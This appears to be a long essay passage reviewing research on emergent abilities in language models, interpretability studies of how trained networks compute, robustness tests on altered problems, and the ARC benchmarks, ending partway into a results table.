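In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. They traced the general idea to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Their examples came from earlier tests of language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. In many of these tests, a model read a few solved examples followed by a new question, without any further training on the task.

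One test mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Scores barely rose between the smallest LaMDA model, which had 2 million weights, and the last one before the jump, even though training computation increased roughly 7,000-fold. Results on MMLU, the collection of exam questions on which Chinchilla did well, followed a similar pattern. Models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, and models with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better.

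The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance when it grew from 62 billion weights to 540 billion, without the change of architecture that GPT-3's developers had suggested. This is only one case, but it is a reason for caution about claims that today's models fail because they lack some component.

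The same jump in ability can occur at different sizes in different model families. A PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance on 14 tasks on which a GPT-3 model almost three times as large did not, possibly because PaLM's training data were better.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as right only if all five are right. If a network gets each token right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵.

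| Accuracy per token | Answers with all five tokens right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

The last column falls steadily as accuracy per token rises, but the middle column starts near zero and then climbs steeply. In a weak network, an improvement from 10% to 30% per token raises the all-or-nothing score to only 0.2%, which a test with 100 questions would usually record as zero. An equally large improvement from 70% to 90% raises the score by 42 percentage points. Someone who saw only the all-or-nothing scores would conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly.

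Schaeffer and his colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps turned into steady improvement. They also kept the all-or-nothing rule but asked many more questions, and found that even the smallest model scored above chance.

They also examined published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that supplied many of the 2022 examples. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives its highest probability to the right option in a multiple-choice question. A model that raises its probability for the right one of two options from 10% to 49% still gets no credit under the second rule, but at 51% it gets full credit. The researchers also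 produced sudden jumps deliberately. They trained small networks to copy photographs, with errors that fell smoothly as the networks grew, and made an "ability" appear suddenly by counting only the copies whose error was below a chosen cut-off.

Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge that the assumption of independent mistakes is false, and GPT-3's results show that this matters. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that the largest model got 80.4% of three-digit additions right but only 9.3% of five-digit ones. If every digit were equally hard, 80.4% on three digits would imply about 93% per digit, and a score of about 70% on five. The scoring rule therefore explains only part of the drop. Each digit must also be harder to get right in longer sums, probably because they involve more carrying and appear less often in text.

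Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quotes Schaeffer as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". His paper makes the more careful claim that some of the reported abilities are probably artefacts of scoring, and it explicitly allows that language models may have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that survive a change of scoring rule

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the paper fully dispelled the idea of emergence. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had already tried scoring rules that gave partial credit on three BIG-Bench tasks where it made sense, and the jumps remained. But on all six tasks they examined closely, the loss on the right answers had been falling while the scores were flat, so the small models were learning something that the scores did not measure.

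Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give a stronger reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 language models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted test scores against each model's loss instead of its size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems), models performed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

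To check that the scoring rule had not caused this, Du and colleagues measured the probability that the models gave to the right option in the exam questions. It too stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached the same threshold. They also explained why another smooth measure, the Brier score, can be misleading. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Consider a model that knows none of the answers to a set of four-option questions. If it puts 70% on an option at random and 10% on each of the others, its average score is

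¼ × 0.12 + ¾ × 1.32 = 1.02.

If a model learns only to assign each option a probability of 25%, its score falls to 0.75. The graph would show steady progress even though the model has become less confident without learning any answers.

Wei and colleagues found that as LaMDA models grew, their probabilities became less extreme. The average loss fell for both right and wrong options, and the two losses diverged only at the size where scores began to rise. This may explain part of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and his co-authors found when they applied the Brier score to LaMDA. A smooth measure can therefore hide a real threshold, although an all-or-nothing measure can also create a false one.

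The threshold of 2.2 depends on the training text and on how the developers divide it into tokens, so it cannot be compared with the losses given earlier for Chinchilla. Other researchers have found models with nearly identical loss that performed quite differently on tasks. Du and colleagues checked smoother measures on the exam questions but not on the word problems. Even so, the exam results are good evidence that scoring rules do not explain every jump.

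People who use these systems can reply more simply that they often need all-or-nothing success. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number may go to the wrong person, and a program with one wrong character may not run. An assistant that writes 3% of programs correctly is nearly useless, while one that writes 77% correctly can save a programmer a lot of work. This change in usefulness is real even if accuracy on each token improved smoothly. Schaeffer and his co-authors accept that the best measure arguably depends on what people want.

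### Why an ability might really appear suddenly

Some tasks require several sub-skills at once. To solve a word problem about train times, a network has to work out what the question asks, convert hours to minutes and subtract. If networks acquired the first skill at 1 billion weights, the second at 5 billion and the third at 20 billion, a network with 5 billion weights would have two of the three skills and still get every answer wrong. The score would then jump at 20 billion. This differs from the five-token example, where every part improves gradually, because here the network lacks a skill entirely until it reaches a certain size.

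Schaeffer and his co-authors describe a hypothesis of this kind by Eric Michaud and colleagues, who suggest that predicting text may consist of many separate sub-tasks, which networks learn in discrete units called quanta. Larger networks can learn more quanta. If there are enough quanta and each affects only a small part of the text, the average loss will fall smoothly even though each appears abruptly. The smooth scaling laws and the sudden jumps would then have the same cause. Nobody has shown that language in general divides up this way.

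In a well-understood small-scale example, a text has mentioned "Maria Kowalska" once and "Maria" appears again. A network can predict "Kowalska" by looking back at what followed "Maria" the first time. Transformers usually do this with two parts. One, in an early layer, labels each token with the token before it, so "Kowalska" carries the label "Maria". The other, in a later layer, finds a token whose label matches the current token and copies it, but this copying cannot work until both parts exist.

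Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting points, and recorded when each part formed. The first part always formed before the second. The ability to copy followed abruptly after a median of 975 training steps, about 15% of the training run. One-layer networks, which have no room for the second part, never learned to copy.

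Chance can also affect whether a network learns an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tested ten networks at each of several sizes on a simple repetition task. All ten learned it at 160 million and 410 million weights. At smaller sizes, some networks learned the task and others never did, although networks of the same size differed only in their starting weights. Developers of very large models usually train just one at each size. If the chance of learning an ability rises smoothly with size, say from 30% to 60% to 100%, they will see either complete failure or complete success at each size, and may mistake the first success for a threshold.

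### Predicting abilities before they appear

In 2022 the emergent abilities were surprises. Wei and colleagues also listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which no model of the time could beat chance, including Python programming challenges and puzzles from Chollet's ARC, and called such tasks prime candidates for future emergence. They were right about some of them. Language models now routinely write working programs, although reward training contributed to this as well as size. But Wei and colleagues could not predict which abilities would emerge next or when.

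Researchers have since become better at forecasting typical scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts how a language model's accuracy will change during further training, based on its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional formula. Accuracy rose steadily with scale on some tasks, levelled off on others and fell on a few, which is one reason a single formula doesn't fit them all well.

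Forecasts can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about one task. A forecaster who was wrong by one point on 65 tasks and by 66 points on the last would have an average error of about two points, but the last task might be the only one that matters to someone worried about a particular dangerous ability.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy often follows a simple formula when developers keep the training method fixed and change only the amount of computation. Forecasts are much noisier outside these conditions. Training after the text-prediction stage makes forecasts less reliable, because it can bring out abilities to very different degrees in models that used similar amounts of computation. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that only a minority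 of formulas for task scores extrapolate reliably. It adds that nobody had tested the earlier methods on graduate-level science questions or olympiad programming, which require the sort of reasoning that matters most for human-level AI.

Howe instead looked inside a network for the parts an ability needs. Once the first part of the copying mechanism had formed, he could forecast when the ability would appear. He fixed his rule before testing it on 20 new networks, half of them wider and half trained on a different artificial language. In 19 of them, the ability appeared within the interval he predicted.

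He then tried to make the rule fail. He designed a language in which the first part of the mechanism is useful by itself, and trained ten networks on it that he had prevented from learning to copy. The first part formed in all ten, and each time the rule raised a false alarm. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of copying in the network's behaviour, raised none. The work is careful, but it is a preprint by one author about tiny networks and an ability whose mechanism was already known. Nobody has a comparable list of the parts a network needs to write a legal argument or plan an experiment.

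Recent work has settled less of the original dispute than either side hoped. Developers can often predict average scores when they scale up a familiar training method, so jumps are not inherently unpredictable. They still cannot reliably predict when a particular difficult ability will appear, especially after reward training. Whether abilities appear suddenly also remains unresolved, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the question as contested in October 2026.

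### Sudden, unpredictable and new in kind

People conflate three claims in the debate about emergence: that abilities appear suddenly, that nobody can predict them, and that they are new in kind. Only the third matters to the question of lineage, because people who see deep learning as separate from building a mind are making a claim about what its methods can produce, not how suddenly or predictably abilities appear.

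The shape of a performance curve does not show whether a network has gained a new ability. Without air resistance, a cannonball fired horizontally at 7 kilometres a second lands a long way off, and one fired at 7.9 never lands. Going into orbit is different in kind from landing far away, even though the cannonball's speed can increase smoothly and Newton described such a shot in the seventeenth century, long before anyone could fire one. In the five-token example, by contrast, the score can jump although the network is only getting better at something it could already do.

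In an early example, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), OpenAI researchers asked models of different sizes who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest models gave no significant probability to the right names. Larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, so they had learned that the answer should be a president but not which one. Only still larger models distinguished between the two questions. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as the models grew, while the kind of mistake changed.

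Showing that an ability is new in kind is harder than showing that a score has risen. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) warns that a model's training data may include the test questions. If it does, nobody can tell whether the model worked out an answer or retrieved it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the input).

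If Lu and colleagues are right, there are fewer new abilities than the long lists suggest, because one general ability, in-context learning, accounts for many entries. But in-context learning would itself be a substantial ability to gain from next-token prediction. A person who works out the rules of an unfamiliar card game by watching two rounds also relies on memory, language and learning from examples, and we don't usually conclude that she has done nothing new.

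The copying mechanism is a clearer case, though a simple one. Before it forms, a network can predict the next token from how often tokens follow one another in its training data. Afterwards, it can also continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, which it can't have memorised. Researchers can find the parts of the network that do this, and they know that ordinary gradient descent produced them. Training can therefore give a network a method it previously lacked, which counts against the idea that more training only improves the same pattern matching. Copying a sequence is still very far from choosing a scientific problem or learning a profession, and the scaling curves don't guarantee that the same process will get that far.

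## Whether trained networks do more than match patterns

Researchers have also examined the inner workings of networks other than those that learned to copy, to test the first section's narrow claim that trained networks answer new problems only by their resemblance to old ones. Other researchers test a network without looking inside it, by slightly changing a problem it can already solve. Some networks have learned exact methods that nobody taught them, while others get most of their answers from rough rules that sometimes fail.

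### A network that adds by going round a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 is 2. Their version used 113 numbers instead of 12, which gives 12,769 possible sums, and they trained the network on 30% of them. The network received each number only as a label, so nothing in the input showed that 57 comes after 56.

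On a 12-hour clock, the method the network learned would work like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle. Each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for 270°, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 150°.
2. Combine the angles with a formula from school trigonometry, cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*. This gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. A similar formula gives a sine of 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.
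3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 60°. The answer 2 is at exactly 60° and scores 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

The right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, which would score 0.998 on a circle with 113 positions. The network avoids near-ties by using several circles, around which the numbers advance at different speeds. Suppose they advance 150° per hour on a second circle. There, 1 and 3 each score −0.87, which cancels their 0.87 from the first circle. The answer 2 scores 1 on both circles, for a total of 2, and no other hour totals more than 1. The trained network used five circles.

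Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting the contribution of any one of the five circles greatly increased the error. Deleting everything except those contributions reduced the error by 70%, so the rest had been mostly noise.

During the first 1,400 passes through the training sums, the network memorised them and did badly on sums it had not seen. Over the next 8,000 passes, it developed the circle method alongside the memorised answers, but its error on new sums hardly changed. Its accuracy on those sums then rose to nearly 100% as the memorised answers faded. This late improvement, called grokking, happened because the training program penalised large weights, and the circle method needs less total weight than thousands of stored answers. Without that penalty or something similar, the networks never switched to the circle method.

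Two papers extend the result. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer turns multiplication on a clock into addition, although multiplication had looked messier. On a clock with seven positions, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 3² is 2, 3³ is 6 and 3⁵ is 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can therefore add the exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 12 is 5 more than 7. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric method in an image generator that received the numbers as pictures.

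These networks are tiny, and each was trained on one task with one rule. Still, they are enough to refute the claim that gradient descent can only produce networks that store examples and measure how closely new inputs resemble them.

### A network that represents a game board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, asked whether a network given only sequences would represent the situation they came from. They used Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show what the board looks like.

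Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares, with no information about the rules, the colours or the grid. After training, its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one particular opening. Its top-ranked move was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

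Next they trained a probe, a small separate network for extracting information from another network's internal numbers. At the best layer, the probe had a 1.7% error rate in classifying squares as empty, black or white, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found a simpler code for the board, which records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white.

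A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the internal numbers until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white, and left the list of moves unchanged. If the network used its representation of the board, it should have predicted the moves legal on the altered board. It did so with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the altered board. On boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

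This is strong evidence, because the unreachable boards cannot resemble any position in the training games. It shows that next-token prediction can produce a working representation of something the network was never shown. But Othello has only 64 squares and a few fixed rules, and 20 million games is a lot of training data.

### Intermediate steps and planned rhymes

A language model is much harder to analyse. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced parts of the model with a substitute that is easier to interpret, because its units, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. They then traced how the features influenced one another and tested their findings by changing the original model's activity.

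When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and contributed to the answer "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The model had therefore computed an intermediate fact that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers found that a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" also contributed to the answer, presumably because the two names often appear together.

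They also asked the model to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active before the model wrote any of the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", the line ended in "green", even though it did not rhyme. Training to predict one token at a time had produced a limited form of planning, since the choice of the last word affected the words before it.

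Anthropic was studying its own model here, as it was in its later work on a shared workspace. The researchers said their technique gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples show that such methods exist in a commercial language model, but not how much of its behaviour depends on them.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that language models did not use a single tidy method, such as the circle method or column addition, for all their sums. The paper studied four models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, as they answered short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps.

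Only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of each layer, were needed for the network to perform well, and 91% of them followed recognisable rules. One neuron was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to different conditions, such as the first number being even.

Many such rules can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose the problem is 226 − 68. One rule adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another adds a point to numbers ending in 8, and a third adds a point to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The numbers 158, 168 and 178 satisfy the first two rules, but only 158, the correct answer, satisfies all three.

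When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The model still solved many of them because other rules also favoured the right answer. The researchers also studied saved copies of another model, Pythia, from different stages of its training. The rules accumulated gradually, and the researchers did not find a separate, more exact method at any stage. The models' mistakes came mostly from rules that failed to apply when they should have, or that gave the right answer too little support.

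Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between memorising sums and following an algorithm. The finding is good evidence that a network can seem competent at arithmetic without having learned a general method. But the models they studied treat numbers such as 226 as single tokens, which makes column addition less useful because the digits are not presented separately. The researchers acknowledge that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

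The clock network is also partly similar to Llama, because it chose its answer by adding up scores from five circles, none of which would have been reliable alone. The important difference is that the circle method works for every pair of numbers on the clock, while the rules in Llama leave gaps.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the task in a similar way when it added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the sum, another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one. It had learned to add and to explain addition separately, and nothing in its training required its explanation to match its method.

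### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can also predict very accurately without finding the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the movements of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions.

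Newton's law of gravitation says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them, so doubling the distance divides the force by four. To test whether the network had learned anything equivalent, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict forces, then used a program to search for a formula that summarised its predictions.

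They did this for five samples of solar systems and obtained five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a simpler learner the planets' masses, positions and velocities directly, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time. They concluded that the transformer had learned local tricks instead of one general law.

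*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to the input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring intervals as no more related than two random words. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, its map of space was poor, and calculating a force that depends on distance requires knowing that distance.

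Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary coordinates instead, and added small errors to the training inputs so that the networks would learn to recover from their own mistakes. What the networks then learned depended on how much of the past they could see:

- With 100 earlier positions, a network represented the shape of the orbit almost perfectly. It was fitting ellipses, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton.
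- With only the current position and the one before it, a network represented the force almost perfectly.

Newton's method can predict a planet's next position from two earlier ones, which are too few to fit an ellipse. A coordinate that has gone from 10 to 12 would reach 14 next if nothing pulled on the planet. If the sun's pull changes that by −0.5, it will reach 13.5. A network given only the two positions has to work out the pull to predict the next one.

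This answers the claim that transformers cannot represent forces, but it does not show that a network would find Newton's law unaided, because the researchers knew the law and chose the restriction that suited it. All their planets also orbited a sun of the same gravitational strength, so the networks never had to learn how the force depends on mass.

The networks that fitted ellipses also predicted better, which is a problem for Sutskever's argument that good enough prediction requires understanding the underlying reality. Training that rewards only prediction does not favor Newton's law over Kepler's ellipses as long as all the planets keep to familiar orbits. Newton's law has the advantage on different problems, such as how to send a rocket to the Moon.

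Vafa and colleagues found the same kind of gap in Othello. They took networks that already predicted moves well and trained them on small new tasks that depended only on the board. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. One network, trained to draw the board, often put discs in the wrong places but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This suggests that a network's representation of the board is only as good as its original task requires, and that the network may not use it for a new task. The result is compatible with that of Li and colleagues, who tested how the network uses its representation in the task it was trained for.

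### Altering familiar problems

If a model solves word problems by reasoning, changing the names in them should not affect its accuracy, and changing the numbers should have little effect. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 language models.

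Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, though the drop was negligible for some, including GPT-4o. One likely reason for the drop is that some of the original questions, which are widely available online, were in the training data. Changing the names had a fairly small effect, changing the numbers had a larger one, and scores fell further as the researchers added steps to the questions.

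Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasise that scores varied between the 50 sets of questions. For Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points. This is weak evidence, because luck alone can produce a gap that large. If a student has an 85% chance of getting each question right and takes 50 tests of 100 questions, the best and worst scores will typically differ by about 16 points.

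Irrelevant information had a much larger effect. Suppose Ana picks 40 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and five of Tuesday's apples are smaller than average. She has 70 apples, but a model that has learned to use every number in a word problem may subtract five. Adding such a clause lowered the scores of all the leading models, with drops ranging from about 17% for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, to about 65% for the worst-affected model. Showing the models several solved examples with similar distractions did not fix the problem.

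Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. The results with irrelevant clauses support the claim about imitation, since the models applied a familiar step where it did not belong. But this evidence does not establish that the models cannot reason logically, because a system can reason and still be distracted. The difference between o1-preview and the weaker models also suggests that models have this fault to different degrees.

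Another test, MATH-Perturb, went further in 2025 by changing difficult competition problems so that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on these than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. Some of the changed problems were harder, but the models also often applied the old method. These models are now well behind the best systems, so the sizes of the drops are out of date. This kind of test is still useful because a model that misapplies old methods can still score well on familiar questions.

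### The Apple puzzle study

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), also from Apple, used puzzles that researchers can make harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

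The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answered more directly. The direct models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. Giving a model the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped, so failure to discover the method was apparently not the problem.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributes much of this to flaws in the tests. Its acknowledgements credit the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and its human author, Alex Lawsen, later called it a joke and admitted that it contained mistakes. But some of its criticisms are easy to check. One puzzle involved ferrying pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions. It has no solution with six pairs and a boat that holds three people, but the Apple researchers counted the models' failure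 to find one as an error.

The output limit is a weaker explanation for the models' failures. Their accuracy had already collapsed at around ten disks, where a solution takes only about 10,000 tokens at ten tokens a move. The limit would matter at 15 disks, where a solution has 32,767 moves and is far too long for the models to write.

Small errors better explain the collapse at ten disks. A model that made each move correctly 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,023 moves in 36% of attempts, and at 99% it would almost never finish. Such a model could still have learned the method. Language models can write a correct program that prints the moves, because the procedure takes only a few lines of code.

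In the Apple study's most interesting result, one model could solve the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but not a river crossing that takes 11 moves. The researchers suspect that the model had seen many more examples of the Tower of Hanoi. The comment replies that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty, since the Tower of Hanoi repeats a simple rule while a river crossing requires a search among many possibilities. Both explanations are plausible, and testing a model on an unfamiliar puzzle that needs as little search as the Tower of Hanoi could distinguish them.

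### How one network can hold both

Gradient descent reduces error and does not generally favor exact methods. The clock network learned an exact method because one rule covered every sum, the training set contained thousands of examples of that rule, and the penalty on large weights discouraged storing answers. A language model encounters three-digit sums only occasionally. A few hundred rules of thumb get most of them right, and an exact method would barely reduce the model's average error over all text.

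Small decisions by the developer can also change which method a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led networks to quite different methods for the same sums in clock arithmetic. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, whether the network fitted ellipses or computed forces depended on how much history it could see.

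A network can contain both an exact method and stored answers for the same task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the clock network's sudden improvement as the point when the general method became competitive with the memorised one, which had been interfering with the general method. The two routes from Dallas to Austin are a similar case in a commercial model.

The narrow claim about pattern recognition is therefore false of the clock network but fairly accurate for Llama's mental arithmetic. A model that adds by rules of thumb may still write programs in some other way, and a model that plans a rhyme may be unable to plan a research project. The exact methods matter to the question of lineage because they came from the same kind of training as the shortcuts. Nobody added a symbolic program to the clock network or told Othello-GPT that there was a board.

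### Whether people would pass the same tests

People fail many tests of this kind. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told primary-school children that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Of the 97 children, 76 calculated an age from these numbers. Like the models in *GSM-Symbolic*, they had learned to combine whatever numbers a school problem contains.

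Adults are also sensitive to the wording of a problem. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only about one person in ten gives the correct answer, A and 7. Most people succeed at a version with the same logic, in which the cards show two drinks and two ages and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age.

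The orbit test would be difficult for people too. Anyone who can catch a ball predicts its path well, yet many university students in a 1980 experiment thought that a ball leaving a curved tube would keep curving, when in fact it goes straight. People observed the planets for thousands of years before Newton found the law of gravitation. Few people would complete a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake if they had to dictate the moves from memory, one every five seconds for 85 minutes.

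Most people would also fail such tests, so failing them does not prove that a system only matches patterns. But this comparison does not excuse every failure by a model. An adult who falls for the question about the captain will probably notice the next trick question, whereas the models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested were still distracted after seeing several worked examples. People can also check and correct a long calculation with pencil and paper. A reasoning model can do this to some extent by writing out its steps, so a fair test would give both the same tools, time and instruction.

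To check whether a network does more than match patterns, researchers can test it much as physics teachers test their students. Teachers explain the law of gravitation, rather than expecting students to rediscover it from a table of planetary positions, and then set unfamiliar problems, such as finding the orbit of a satellite around Mars. A student who has only memorised examples will usually fail by the third or fourth problem.

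## How far current systems solve problems that are new to them

Sceptics of deep learning have argued for years that trained networks only match patterns, and so should fail at problems where remembering similar cases does not help. This prediction is hard to test because developers train leading models on much of the public internet and can generate millions of practice problems for them. A puzzle that no person has seen before may still closely resemble one in a model's training data.

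### Puzzles that need no preparation

François Chollet created his ARC puzzles in 2019 to get round this difficulty. The solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured input and output grids, then applies it to a new input. In a simple puzzle, the first input might have a red square in the middle of an empty grid, and the output would have it at the bottom. In the second pair, a blue L-shape hovers above a grey bar in the input and rests on the bar in the output. The new input has a green square floating directly above a yellow one. Most people will conclude that things fall, and will put the yellow square at the bottom with the green one on top of it, although neither example had two falling objects.

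Each puzzle has its own rule, which draws only on ideas that people grasp very early in life, such as that objects persist and collide. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles used for official scoring got 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Language models at first solved almost none of the puzzles. Chollet told Fast Company that it is "a big red flashing light" when the most advanced systems fail at something a child can do.

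As the sceptics predicted, language models that answer without a separate reasoning stage still did badly on the 2019 puzzles in March 2026, after years of growth in size and training data (*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Reasoning models did much better, so ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, released a harder set called ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. The average person scores 60%, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3.0%, according to the May 2025 forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

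### From grids to games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. In one game, players have to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols, but must first work out which coloured shape they control and which are dangerous.

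The games wait for each move, so quick reflexes do not help. Luck hardly helps either, because ARC Prize aimed to exclude levels that random moves would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for each game's introductory level.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the AI needed compared with people:

score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the AI took, and *h* is the median number taken by the people who completed the level. If people needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, it gets 25%. With 100 actions, it would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1 to 5, so an AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

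Scores on both tests rose quickly. The figures below come from the 2025 forum post, the ARC-AGI-3 paper, ARC Prize's analysis of its 2025 competition, ARC Prize's *Results* (scores up to 20 November 2026), and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
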